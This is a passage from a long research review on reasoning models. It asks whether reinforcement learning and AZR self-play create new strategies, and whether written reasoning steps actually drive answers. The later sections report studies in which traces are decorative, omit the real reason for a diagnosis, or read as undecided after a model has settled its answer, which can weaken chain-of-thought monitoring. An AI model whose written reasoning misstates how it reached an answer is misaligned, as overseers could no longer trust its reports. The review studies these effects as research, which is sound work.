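|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
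| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Accuracy on a single attempt rose steadily while the number of problems within reach fell slightly, even among the problems the model was practising.

The paper's claim that base models "consistently surpass" trained ones is a little too strong. In a comparison of six training algorithms on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, all six trained models solved more problems than the base model when given 256 attempts per problem. The differences were only 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points, but the base model solved 96.2% of the problems, so there was little room to improve.

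Comparing which problems a model solves before and after training is more informative than comparing its average scores. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of 30 problems and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. On about 50 consecutive coding problems, another model solved 23 before training and 20 afterwards, including one it had not solved before.

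Some of the correct maths answers could be lucky guesses. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. A model with more varied answers is more likely to hit the right one by chance, which could favour base models. Yue and colleagues therefore read the successful reasoning traces for the hardest AIME problems. Leaving out one unclear case, they found at least one valid trace for five of the base model's six problems and four of the trained model's six. Guessing probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, especially since the same pattern appeared in coding, where a program has to pass a set of tests.

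By contrast, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. So pass@k can detect when a model becomes able to solve new problems, but it mostly showed no such gain after outcome-only reinforcement learning.

Yue and colleagues also asked whether the base model could have written the trained model's responses. They used perplexity,

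$$(p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T)^{-1/T},$$

where $p_1$ to $p_T$ are the probabilities that a model gives to the $T$ tokens of a response, one after another. Perplexity is low when these probabilities are high. The trained model's responses had a low perplexity under the base model, similar to that of the responses the base model was most likely to write.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the comparison covered only two problems and perplexity averages over all the tokens in a response. Suppose the base model gives one decisive token in a 1,000-token response a probability of 0.001 instead of nearly 1. That makes the whole response about 1,000 times less likely but raises its perplexity by less than 1%. A new strategy might depend on a few such tokens.

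### AZR with many attempts

Chae and colleagues ran the same test on AZR, comparing Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with their AZR versions on two sets of programming problems and the AIME. AZR did better with few attempts. The base models did better with many, but not by a statistically significant margin. The paper shows the results only as curves and doesn't describe the significance test.

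Chae and colleagues conclude that self-play preserves the base model's abilities better than ordinary reinforcement learning does. They suspect that the proposer helps by supplying varied tasks. But they don't report pass@k for ordinary reinforcement learning on the same two models, and a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. The result provides no evidence that AZR let the models solve new problems, and only weak evidence that they lost the ability to solve any.

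Chae and colleagues also tracked policy entropy, the average of $-\log P$ over the tokens a model writes. Entropy falls as the model becomes more certain of its next token, and it fell during AZR training at both sizes. It stayed higher in a 3B run where only the solver was trained. They suggest that training both roles puts twice the pressure on the same network.

Falling entropy is consistent with a model settling on methods it already had, but it can't show which methods those are. A model could also become more certain because it has learned a new strategy well.

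Measurements of the parameters have the same limitation, because a small or straight-line change in them can still have a large effect on what a model writes. About 46% of the 7B model's parameters did not change during AZR training, more than in models fine-tuned on demonstrations but less than in models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) found that parameters change in roughly straight lines, and argues from this that training mostly strengthens reasoning established in its earliest stages.

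### Can training reach an answer with zero probability?

Chae and colleagues support their conclusion with a mathematical argument that they take from an early version of Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*. They describe each training step as

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)\,w_t(y,x)}{Z_t(x)}.$$

Here $\pi_t(y \mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ to question $x$, the weight $w_t$ depends on the reward, and $Z_t$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response with zero probability stays at zero whatever its weight, so if the base model gives every correct response zero probability, AZR can never find one. The argument is that self-play can't produce responses outside the base model's support, which is the set of responses it gives nonzero probability.

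The algebra is right, but it rules out almost nothing. A language model's last step turns each token's score into a probability above zero, so every response of finite length has some chance of appearing. Wu and colleagues make this point in a later version of their paper, where they also softened the subtitle from "Why RLVR May Not Escape Its Origin" to "Why RLVR May or May Not Escape Its Origin".

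Chae and colleagues offer a second version of the argument for responses whose probability is tiny but not zero. They argue that the total probability of such responses can grow by at most a fixed factor at each step, and conclude that it stays negligible. But this growth compounds, so a factor of 1.02 would allow the total to grow about 20,000-fold over AZR's 500 steps.

The formula also treats each response's probability as a separate number, although all the probabilities depend on the same parameters. A model that learns to test its guesses on one kind of program may become more likely to test them on other kinds, including in responses it has never sampled.

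Wu and colleagues prove that if training only shifted probability towards correct answers, separately for each question, expected pass@k could never fall. Yet trained models fail some problems they could solve before, so training must also do something else. Changes made for one question probably affect others. If these side effects can stop a model from finding some solutions, they could also let it find new ones.

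Still, a strategy that the base model almost never uses can in practice be as hard to reinforce as one it never uses. If the base model used a strategy once in a million responses, the strategy would have only about a 17% chance of appearing at all among the 192,000 responses of an AZR run. Even then, training could reinforce it only if it led to a correct answer.

### Problems gained and lost

Wu and colleagues therefore used a count instead of theoretical support. They gave the original and trained models up to 8,192 attempts at each maths problem, then counted the problems solved by only the original model, only the trained model, both or neither.

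Their main example is ProRL, a long reinforcement learning run designed to keep the model exploring. The developers of ProRL had argued that such training expands what a model can reason about, and four of them also co-wrote *The Invisible Leash*. ProRL started from a small Qwen model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, not from a base model. The table shows the results for the second version of ProRL.

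| Questions | Solved by both | Only by ProRL | Only by the starting model | By neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 1,349 | 9 | 62 | 127 |
| Other subjects | 1,039 | 39 | 113 | 666 |

ProRL gained 48 questions and lost 175. Some questions would change category if the researchers repeated the sampling, because a model may solve a very hard question once in 8,192 attempts or not at all. But if these changes were due to chance alone, gains and losses should be about equal. Losses outnumbered gains for all eight trained models in the study, though in several cases only slightly.

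Guessing is a bigger concern in Wu and colleagues' experiments than in Yue and colleagues'. A model that made 8,192 random guesses at an AIME problem would almost certainly hit the right answer, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that checking only final answers can let bad reasoning through.

They also used puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated tasks. In one, the model must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. In another, BoxNet, the answers are structured lists.

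| Task | Starting model, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Most attempts tested | Starting model, most attempts | ProRL, most attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Colouring 20 points | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| BoxNet | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |

On the colouring puzzle, whether ProRL seems to have a new skill depends heavily on the number of attempts allowed. With 16 attempts, the starting model solved 4% of the puzzles and ProRL solved them all, but with 4,096 attempts the starting model solved 90%. ProRL's skill on BoxNet is more likely to be new, because the gap between the two models was still wide after 16,384 attempts.

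Even if the starting model fails every attempt, that can't prove that training created the ability, because the model might still succeed rarely. If it fails all $n$ attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success probability is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is about 1 in 2,700 for 8,192 attempts.

Some of the apparent gains on these puzzles could also come from formatting. ProRL had learned the expected answer format by training on Reasoning Gym, while the starting model often gave its answers in a form that the checking program rejected. Wu and colleagues corrected for many of these mismatches before counting, but they still list better formatting as a possible cause of the remaining gains.

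In another experiment, they trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems, one with demonstrations and the other with outcome-only reinforcement learning. With one attempt per problem on Minerva, the reinforcement learning copy scored 41% and the demonstration copy 36%. With 256 attempts, the demonstration copy reached 67%, the original model 63% and the reinforcement learning copy 55%. This result, like the one from the model that learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, suggests that training on demonstrations adds new solutions more readily than reinforcement learning does.

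Wu and colleagues' results also show that token entropy and the variety of answers can move in opposite directions. The first version of ProRL became less certain of individual tokens, with average entropy rising from 0.44 to 0.52, but its final answers became less varied, with their entropy falling from 1.30 to 0.66. The fall in AZR's token entropy therefore doesn't show that it came to use fewer strategies.

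### Building a strategy from smaller skills

The best reply to the sharpening view is that a strategy can be new even if the model already had every skill it combines. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves a model's performance on sub-tasks it can already solve, until it can chain them into reasoning that the base model lacked. Wu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for ProRL's gains. In the colouring puzzle, for example, a model may often choose a suitable colour for one point but rarely colour every point correctly in the same answer.

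Suppose a task takes five steps, and a base model gets each step right 20% of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the task once in 3,125 attempts. If training raised the success rate for each step to 90%, the model would solve the task 59% of the time.

Now suppose the task takes ten such steps. The base model would succeed about once in ten million attempts and the trained model 35% of the time. With 8,192 attempts, the base model would have about a 93% chance of solving the five-step task at least once, but it would almost certainly fail the ten-step task. Pass@k would therefore suggest that training sharpened an existing ability in the first case and created a new one in the second, even though training did the same thing in both.

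A model that practised only the ten-step task would almost never earn a reward, so it would have to start with shorter tasks, which AZR's proposer might supply.

Trial and error on an inversion task draws on several skills, including guessing inputs and simulating programs. A base model might have all of these skills but rarely combine them. If self-play led the model to combine them reliably, that training could be described either as creating a new strategy or as bringing out skills learned in pretraining.

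### Signs of the strategies before training

Other researchers look for the behaviours themselves rather than correct answers. Yue and colleagues reproduce an answer to an AIME problem that Qwen2.5-7B wrote before any reinforcement learning, chosen from 2,048 attempts. In the problem, all 900 residents of a town own candy hearts, 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs and 562 own a garden spade. Of the residents, 437 own exactly two of the four things and 234 own exactly three. The model has to find how many own all four.

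Adding the four ownership figures gives 2,024, which counts each resident once for everything they own. Removing the extra counts leads to

$$2024 - 437 - 2 \times 234 - 3x = 900,$$

so $x$ is 73.

The model sets up this equation but makes an arithmetic mistake and gets a negative number of residents. It notes that this is impossible and starts again. When it reaches another contradiction, it writes "Let's try a different approach." It then returns to the first equation and gets 73.

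Yue and colleagues present this as correct reasoning, but the final attempt contains two mistakes. The model totals the ownership figures as 1,924 instead of 2,024 and adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. Both results are 100 too low, so the mistakes cancel out. The trace is therefore poor evidence that the base model could solve the problem by sound reasoning, though it is good evidence that the model could already check a result, reject it and try again.

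Zeng and colleagues' labels also showed that verification and enumeration were common in Qwen2.5-7B from the start of training. Liu and colleagues found "Aha" and "wait" in the output of DeepSeek-V3-Base. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites Gandhi and colleagues' work on Qwen and Llama as further evidence that backtracking and verification exist in base models. It also cites Venhoff and colleagues, who concluded that training mainly teaches a model when to use such behaviours.

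Wu and colleagues also cite a 2025 study suggesting that models can benefit even from noisy or spurious rewards. A model can't learn which strategy works from a reward unrelated to correctness, so any gain would have to come from something the model already had, such as a tendency that the training algorithm happened to strengthen.

All this makes it unlikely that reinforcement learning created these behaviours in the Qwen models. The evidence is less clear for models that rarely showed them before training. Zeng and colleagues found that enumeration and verification became three to four times as common in Llama-3.1-8B, so training clearly changed how often the model used them. But the model must already have used them occasionally for the increase to be measured this way.

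### Which choices training changes

Zhang and colleagues measured what a base model needs from its trained version to perform as well. They used Qwen3-4B-Base and a copy trained with GRPO on maths problems, without demonstrations. Training raised accuracy on a single attempt at 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%.

At each position in a response, the researchers compared the base and trained models' most likely tokens. If the tokens matched, the base model sampled the next token as usual. If they differed, the researchers inserted the trained model's token, and the base model continued from there. The inserted tokens made up only about 4% of the total, but accuracy rose to 18.4%, a rise equal to 90.5% of the gain from training.

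The table compares this with simpler changes to the base model.

| Method | Correct on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Starting every response with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's own top choice wherever the models disagree | 14.7% |
| The trained model's choice wherever the models disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |
| Inserting "Wait" according to a fixed rule | 4.5% |

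The trained model nearly always opened with "Alright, I have this problem", while the base model opened in many different ways. Starting the base model's answers with the single word "Alright" produced about a third of the gain from training. The word contains no mathematics, so it must have led the base model to use a better way of working that it already had. This is strong evidence that training brought out an existing strategy, at least for that part of the gain.

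By contrast, adding "Wait" to the base model's responses lowered its accuracy, perhaps because reflection helps only when there is something to reconsider. Although the trained model used the word 5.7 times per response and the base model 0.3 times, a rule that inserted it after certain formulas more than halved the base model's accuracy. When the researchers instead inserted "Wait" wherever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens, all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong.

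The rest of the gain is harder to interpret. The trained model's 4% of a long response is a lot of text, more than the "few decisions" in the paper's subtitle suggests. In 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, the trained model's choices changed the text about 240 times per response. Most of these changes were to ordinary words, and about 2% were to numbers. That many changes could give the base model a plan or correct a key calculation. The base model wrote the other 96% of the tokens, but it may not have been able to find the method by itself.

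Zhang and colleagues also tested sharpening directly, without any reward. They used a sampling method that makes likely responses even more likely by raising the probability of each whole response to the fourth power and rescaling the results. Accuracy on MATH500 improved from 71.1% to 73.5%, well short of the trained model's 84.4%, and accuracy on the AIME problems did not improve.

This method favours likely responses whether or not they are right. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.6, the right answer 0.3 and another wrong answer 0.1. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them would reduce the right answer's share to about 0.2. Reinforcement learning would raise it, because the reward depends on correctness. The method also worked poorly on long responses, and more of them ended without an answer. The experiment therefore rules out the idea that training only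 makes the base model's likely responses more likely, but training could still be selecting good responses from those the base model could already write.

With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems and the trained model 61.4%, so training again gave no advantage. The combination of the two models solved 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model fell just short of significance. Training may have taught the model useful choices while also making its responses too uniform to benefit fully from them. If so, a trained model's score with many attempts understates what it has learned.

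Zhang and colleagues' method would suit AZR's inversion tasks, because AZR and its Qwen base model use the same tokens. If Qwen could simulate the programs correctly on its own and needed AZR's choices only to start another guess, training would mainly have taught the model when to keep searching. If Qwen also needed AZR's numbers in the middle of each simulation, training would have improved the model's ability to simulate programs, which the search depends on.

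## Whether the written steps produce the answer

A model could learn to write out a search and still give an answer that was determined before it wrote the first guess. Researchers test for this mostly by changing the written steps and checking whether the answer changes too.

### Three roles a step can play

Suppose a model multiplies 48 by 25 and writes "48 divided by 4 is 12" before it answers 1,200. This step could play one of three roles:

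- Its content matters. The model uses the 12 and multiplies it by 100.
- Only the extra computation matters. A network does a limited amount of work for each token, so a longer trace gives it more chances to compute, whatever the tokens are.
- The step is decoration. The network had already arrived at 1,200 and would have given that answer anyway.

Each role predicts something different when researchers interfere with the step.

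| Role of the step | Delete it | Change the 12 to 13 | Replace it with irrelevant text of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its content matters | Worse answers | The answer becomes 1,300 | Worse answers |
| Only the extra computation matters | Worse answers | No change | No change |
| Decoration | No change | No change | No change |

Real results are rarely this clear, because a model may recalculate and correct the 13, or another step may contain the same number, so that changing only one of them leaves the answer the same. A changed answer is therefore stronger evidence that the model used the written step than an unchanged answer is that it didn't.

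The parts of a trace that affect the answer also may not be the parts a reader would notice. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that a trace stores the state of a computation between one token and the next, and that its meaning in English may be a poor guide to what it stores. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that removing everything except numbers and symbols from a trace had little effect on performance. On one set of multiplication problems, models even did better when a single special token replaced the digits of each number, although this worked less well on problems with larger numbers.

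### Resampling a trace from one sentence onward

A common test is to stop the model partway through its trace and make it answer immediately. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this 100 times at every sentence and measured how much each sentence shifted the answers. Calculations had the largest effect. But a plan can't change the answer until the model has carried it out, so this test necessarily underestimates how much plans matter.

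They therefore also let the model keep writing. For each sentence $S$, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence $T$ at that point. They discarded the cases where $T$ meant much the same as $S$, and then compared the final answers:

$$\mathrm{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big].$$

Here $A$ is the final answer with the original sentence, and $A'$ is the final answer with a different sentence in its place. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is zero if $A$ and $A'$ have the same distribution and grows as their distributions become more different. Suppose the model answers 19 in 80% of the continuations with $S$ but in only 30% of those without it, and otherwise answers 20. The importance of $S$ is then about 0.58, using natural logarithms.

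In this design, everything before the sentence is the same in both groups, and only chance determines which sentence the model writes. Any decision the network had already made would affect both groups equally, so any difference in their answers has to come from the sentence.

By this measure, sentences that state a plan or express doubt, including those that backtrack, mattered more than calculations. One problem asks how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. The model began with the shortcut that each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20. The correct answer is 19 because the first 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110.

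The model's chance of reaching the correct answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and jumped at sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal first. It then calculated 419,430 and got 19 digits from that. It noticed the conflict with 20, checked its arithmetic and worked out that the 20 included a leading zero. Forcing an answer right after sentence 13 would not have shown the importance of this decision, because the model hadn't yet done the calculation.

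This is the best evidence that written plans can affect the answer, but it comes from 20 traces by one 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Bogdan and colleagues chose ten maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, where a single sentence is most likely to change the result. They looked only at sentences written before the point after which over 98% of continuations agreed on the answer. Most steps that don't affect the answer probably come after that point, so we can't tell from these results how common they are.

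### Scoring every step

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, tried to measure how much of a trace has no effect on the model's answer. They changed the numbers in one step by 1 to 3, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how much its confidence in its original final answer changed. If a step contained no numbers, they deleted it instead.

They ran the comparison twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed as well. The True Thinking Score is the average size of the two effects:

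$$\mathrm{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|\Delta_{\mathrm{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\mathrm{changed}}|\big).$$

The second comparison is meant to detect steps that repeat earlier information. Suppose that changing a step lowers the model's confidence only from 0.98 to 0.97 when the earlier steps are intact, but from 0.60 to 0.10 when they contain errors. The score is the average of the two drops, (0.01 + 0.50)/2, or 0.255, whereas the first comparison alone would give 0.01 and make the step look useless.

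The researchers tested eleven models and classed a step as decorative if it scored 0.005 or less. On the MATH problems, nearly 60% of the steps in Qwen3.6-35B's traces were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the low-scoring steps were calculations. On harder competition problems, only 6.4% of the steps written by a 7-billion-parameter model scored above 0.3.

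Some decorative steps looked like careful checking. In one trace, the model finds that the side of an octagon is $10\sqrt{2} - 10$, or about 4.142 inches, and rounds it to 4.14. It then writes "Wait, but let me compute" and works out the same number to more decimal places. Each sentence of this check scored below 0.005, which is unsurprising because the trace already contained the answer.

In other cases, the model didn't use a check that contained useful information. The researchers planted errors before a correct check and looked at cases where the model still gave the wrong answer. Adding a steering vector to the activations for the check corrected the answer in up to about 51% of these cases.

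The scores probably exaggerate how much of a trace is decorative, because they are based on answers the model has to give immediately. If a model is far from a solution, its confidence in the eventual answer may be close to zero with or without an early step, even if all the later steps depend on it. A plan without numbers is especially likely to score too low, because the researchers delete it and ask for an answer before the model could have carried it out.

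They also removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from complete traces and gave the rest back to the model, and it kept most of its accuracy. Removing high-scoring steps reduced accuracy much more. This suggests that the score helps identify which steps the model needs once the trace exists. But a trace with its plan removed can still contain the results that the plan led to, so the test doesn't show that the model could have written those results without the plan.

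Further training on shortened traces made Nemotron3-Nano-30B write less on MATH, while its accuracy stayed at 88%. Zhao, Sun and colleagues report a 66% reduction in length, but their table shows a drop from 732 tokens to 488, which is 33%.

### Whether reflection changes the first answer

Reflection is easier to test than most steps because the model has often given an answer before it starts reflecting. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, used a language model to find every complete answer in a trace. They counted everything after the first answer as reflection and checked whether the answer changed. Human reviewers judged 94% of a sample of 426 extractions to be correct.

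In a study of eight reasoning models, each model produced 3,427 traces on five sets of maths problems. Over 90% of reflections repeated the previous answer, right or wrong, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

Continuing past the first answer can still be useful. When the researchers used software to stop Qwen3-8B at its first answer, it wrote 29.9% fewer tokens, but its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Continuing therefore eliminated about a fifth of its mistakes, although some of the difference may have come from the software stopping the model in the wrong place.

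Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of the first answer rose by 7.7 points and the contribution of reflection rose by 0.1. In the 32-billion-parameter model, they rose by 4.6 and 0.3. Both models had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, so the result may not apply to training that starts from a base model. The result fits their finding that training on traces with more reflection mainly improves first answers. They suggest this is because such traces contain more ways of solving the same problem.

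Their definition leaves out some interesting cases, because it counts a change of method as part of the first try if the model hasn't yet reached an answer, as in the base-16 problem before it commits to 20. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of method anywhere in the trace. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with GRPO and had GPT-4o label more than a million traces on maths, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a crowded grid.

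Such changes appeared in about 6.3% of traces and didn't become more common with training. In the main 1.5-billion-parameter model, traces with a change were correct 2.57% of the time and the others 16.44%. This comparison is misleading because about 83% of the changes came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without them. On maths alone, the figures were 14.4% and 32.7%, and a gap of about eight points remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same problem.

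Even that gap doesn't prove that changing course does harm, because a model has more reason to change its method when an attempt is already going badly. To test the effect directly, the researchers had the model try again with the words "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On maths, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong.

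This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that inserting "Wait" after certain formulas lowered a base model's accuracy. But here the cue followed a complete attempt instead of interrupting one. The cue also includes a general instruction to reason step by step, which can by itself help a small model. The experiment therefore shows that asking for another attempt can be useful, but not how much of the gain comes from reconsidering.

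### Training on traces from the wrong problem

None of these tests separates the effect of a step's content from that of the extra computation the step allows. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by training models on traces unrelated to the problem.

The models had to find a path through a maze on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. The example traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. For each cell $n$ that it might explore next, A\* calculates

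$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the distance left to the goal. It always explores the cell with the lowest total. A cell four steps from the start, three columns and two rows from the goal, has a total of 4 + 5 = 9. The trace records each cell when the algorithm adds it to its list and again when it explores it, with its coordinates and both numbers. It is a complete written search, and software can check every line.

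The researchers trained networks with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One group's training data contained only the correct path for each maze. The second group's data also included the correct A\* trace, and the third group's included a trace from a different maze. The researchers then trained the networks in the two trace groups further with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The table shows results on new mazes of the kind each network had trained on.

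| Kind of maze | Traces in training | Correct paths before reinforcement learning | Correct paths after | Valid traces among correct answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors without loops | None | 10.0% | Not tested | No traces |
| Corridors without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 89.6% | 97%, 98% |
| Corridors without loops | From other mazes | 83.3% | 99.5% | 0%, 0% |
| Scattered walls, loops allowed | Correct | 56.2% | 89.1% | 81%, 43% |
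| Scattered walls, loops allowed | From other mazes | 89.1% | 98.5% | 0%, 0% |

The networks trained on incorrect traces never wrote a valid search, yet they found more correct paths than the networks trained on correct traces. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the final answer also made the traces less reliable in one case. The network trained on correct traces for mazes with loops gained 33 points in accuracy, but the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell by almost half.

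The network may use the extra tokens to work on the real maze in its activations while it writes about another maze. Or the irrelevant traces may have helped during training, for example by teaching the network how the cells of a grid connect. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it changed the training data. Consistency among the traces also seems to matter. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 mazes, mixing a few wrong traces into the correct ones lowered accuracy, but accuracy recovered as the share of wrong traces increased.

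This may not fully carry over to models such as AZR. The maze networks had never learned a language, so they could learn what a trace meant only from the maze examples. A pretrained model has learned from trillions of tokens in which later words depend on the meaning of earlier ones, so it is much more likely to follow what it has written. Pan and colleagues found this with code comments, where comments from the wrong problem did serious harm. The maze networks had also copied traces in a fixed format, whereas AZR developed its own through rewards.

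Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the comparison by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, and report largely similar results. This makes it harder to dismiss the effect as a quirk of small networks. The results show that a model can learn to benefit from a trace with no relevant content, but not whether the traces that models write for themselves contain relevant content.

Maze experiments give another reason not to infer much from the growing length of AZR's responses. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) found that the length of a maze trace matched the problem's difficulty only when the maze resembled those in training.

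### How dependence changes with difficulty

Some problems, such as the longer star-shaped puzzles, are too long for a network to solve without writing anything down. If a model solves such a problem only when it writes a trace, the trace as a whole must contribute to the answer.

The argument is sound, but the model might need the trace only for the extra computation, and some of the steps could still be useless. A necessary trace can also be incomplete. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) describes a medical task in which the patient's sex strongly influenced the diagnosis, but the trace almost never gave it as a reason.

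Two studies from 2026 looked at how the answer's dependence on the written steps varies with difficulty. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared when DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B settled on an answer with when their written reasoning showed it. A probe predicted the final answer from the activations up to each point in the trace, and a separate test made the model answer at that point. Another language model read the same part of the trace and judged whether it had reached an answer.

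On MMLU-Redux, whose multiple-choice questions mostly test knowledge, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, while the language model reading the trace reached similar accuracy only later. DeepSeek-R1's answer was in effect settled early, but the text it then produced read as if the answer were still open. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, all the methods started close to chance and improved together.

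The researchers measured the difference between the probe's and the reader's rates of improvement. A value near zero means the text reveals an answer about as fast as the network arrives at it. For DeepSeek-R1, the value was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS, it fell only from 0.435 to 0.227, so its text lagged well behind the network even on hard questions.

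Stopping the models once the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, and their answers were about as accurate. This is stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy alone, because it shows that the models could answer about as well without the rest of the trace. It also fits the finding by Kang and colleagues that models reflect more on easy problems than on hard ones.

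Backtracking, though, appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction changed substantially at some point, so it was not just for show. But the results were inconsistent on whether the backtracking and the change in prediction happened at the same time, so a sentence such as "Wait" may indicate that the model is uncertain without causing the change in its answer. That would help explain why d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found lower accuracy in traces with a change of method.

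Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether Gemma-2-9B's final answers depend on its written steps. They took problems the model had solved in at least three steps, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. If the final answer was wrong, they counted the error as having carried through.

| Set of problems | Gemma's usual accuracy | Errors that carried through |
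|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (knowledge questions) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The comparison isn't quite fair because the researchers changed numbers and operators in the word problems but inserted false statements in the other two sets. They therefore also tested false statements on the word problems, where the errors carried through to the answer in 6.5% of cases, and changed numbers on an arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard, where they did so in 64.5%. Difficulty clearly matters for both kinds of error.

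They also attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty and only 0.8% to the kind of error. This understates the role of the kind of error. On BIG-Bench Hard's three calculation tasks, false statements carried through to the answer only 18.6–24.2% of the time, compared with 64.5% for changed numbers. A model that is adding up numbers has to use the numbers in its trace, but it can easily ignore a false statement, even a confident one.

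A low figure doesn't prove that the written steps had no effect on the answer, either. The model could read the question and all the earlier steps, so it may have recalculated the corrupted step. On hard problems, some answers might have been wrong even without a planted error. But the wrong continuations reused more of the planted words than the continuations that ignored the error, which suggests that many of the wrong ones followed it.

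Training also changes the pattern. Errors in the trace carried through to the answer less often in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and difficulty had less effect on how often they did. Jia and Mu attribute this to reinforcement learning, but the model learned its style of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's traces, so those examples may be the cause instead. A model that often checks its work can depend on its trace and still recover from a mistake in it.

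### What this implies for AZR's strategies

None of these studies tested AZR, so what follows is an inference from other models. The same strategy may also include some steps that determine the answer and some that don't.

Trial and error on inversion tasks leads most directly to the answer, because the model submits the guess it accepts. In the trace with the running totals, the model submitted the last list and target it had tested. If researchers changed the list just before the final answer, the model would probably submit the changed version. The effect of the failed guesses is less certain. They matter if they steer the model away from bad inputs, but it might have found the same list without them.

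With Python, researchers can test whether the model acts on its simulations. After a wrong guess, they could change the simulated output in the trace to match the required one. If the model then submits the wrong input, the written result determines when it stops searching. They could also make a correct guess appear to fail and see whether the model keeps searching. If the model stops at the correct input in both cases, it gets its answer from something other than the written test.

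A check made after the program is finished has much less chance to influence the answer. In AZR's sorting example, the model kept its program even though the check had apparently failed. Similarly, reflection rarely changed an answer in the maths results. But a maths model usually gives an answer as its conclusion, while a solver on an inversion task may give a guess to test it. Corrections should therefore be more common in trial and error than in the reflections that Kang and colleagues counted.

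Whether a model needs its written enumeration to solve a deduction task probably depends on the length of the list. To find which two of the numbers 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10 multiply to 10, a network hardly needs to write out all ten pairs. With 50 numbers, it would have 1,225 pairs to check and would be far more likely to need its written results. In the trace where a model counted values in a list one position at a time, the answer may well depend on the written steps, because each set of counts follows from the one before. Changing one count and letting the model continue would show whether it uses the written counts.

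The resampling experiments suggest that plan comments may affect the program, since sentences that stated a plan had some of the largest effects. But if AZR's reasoning trace already contains the plan, resampling a comment would change little, while resampling the sentence in the trace where the model chose the method could change the whole program. Researchers would need to try both before concluding that a plan had no effect.

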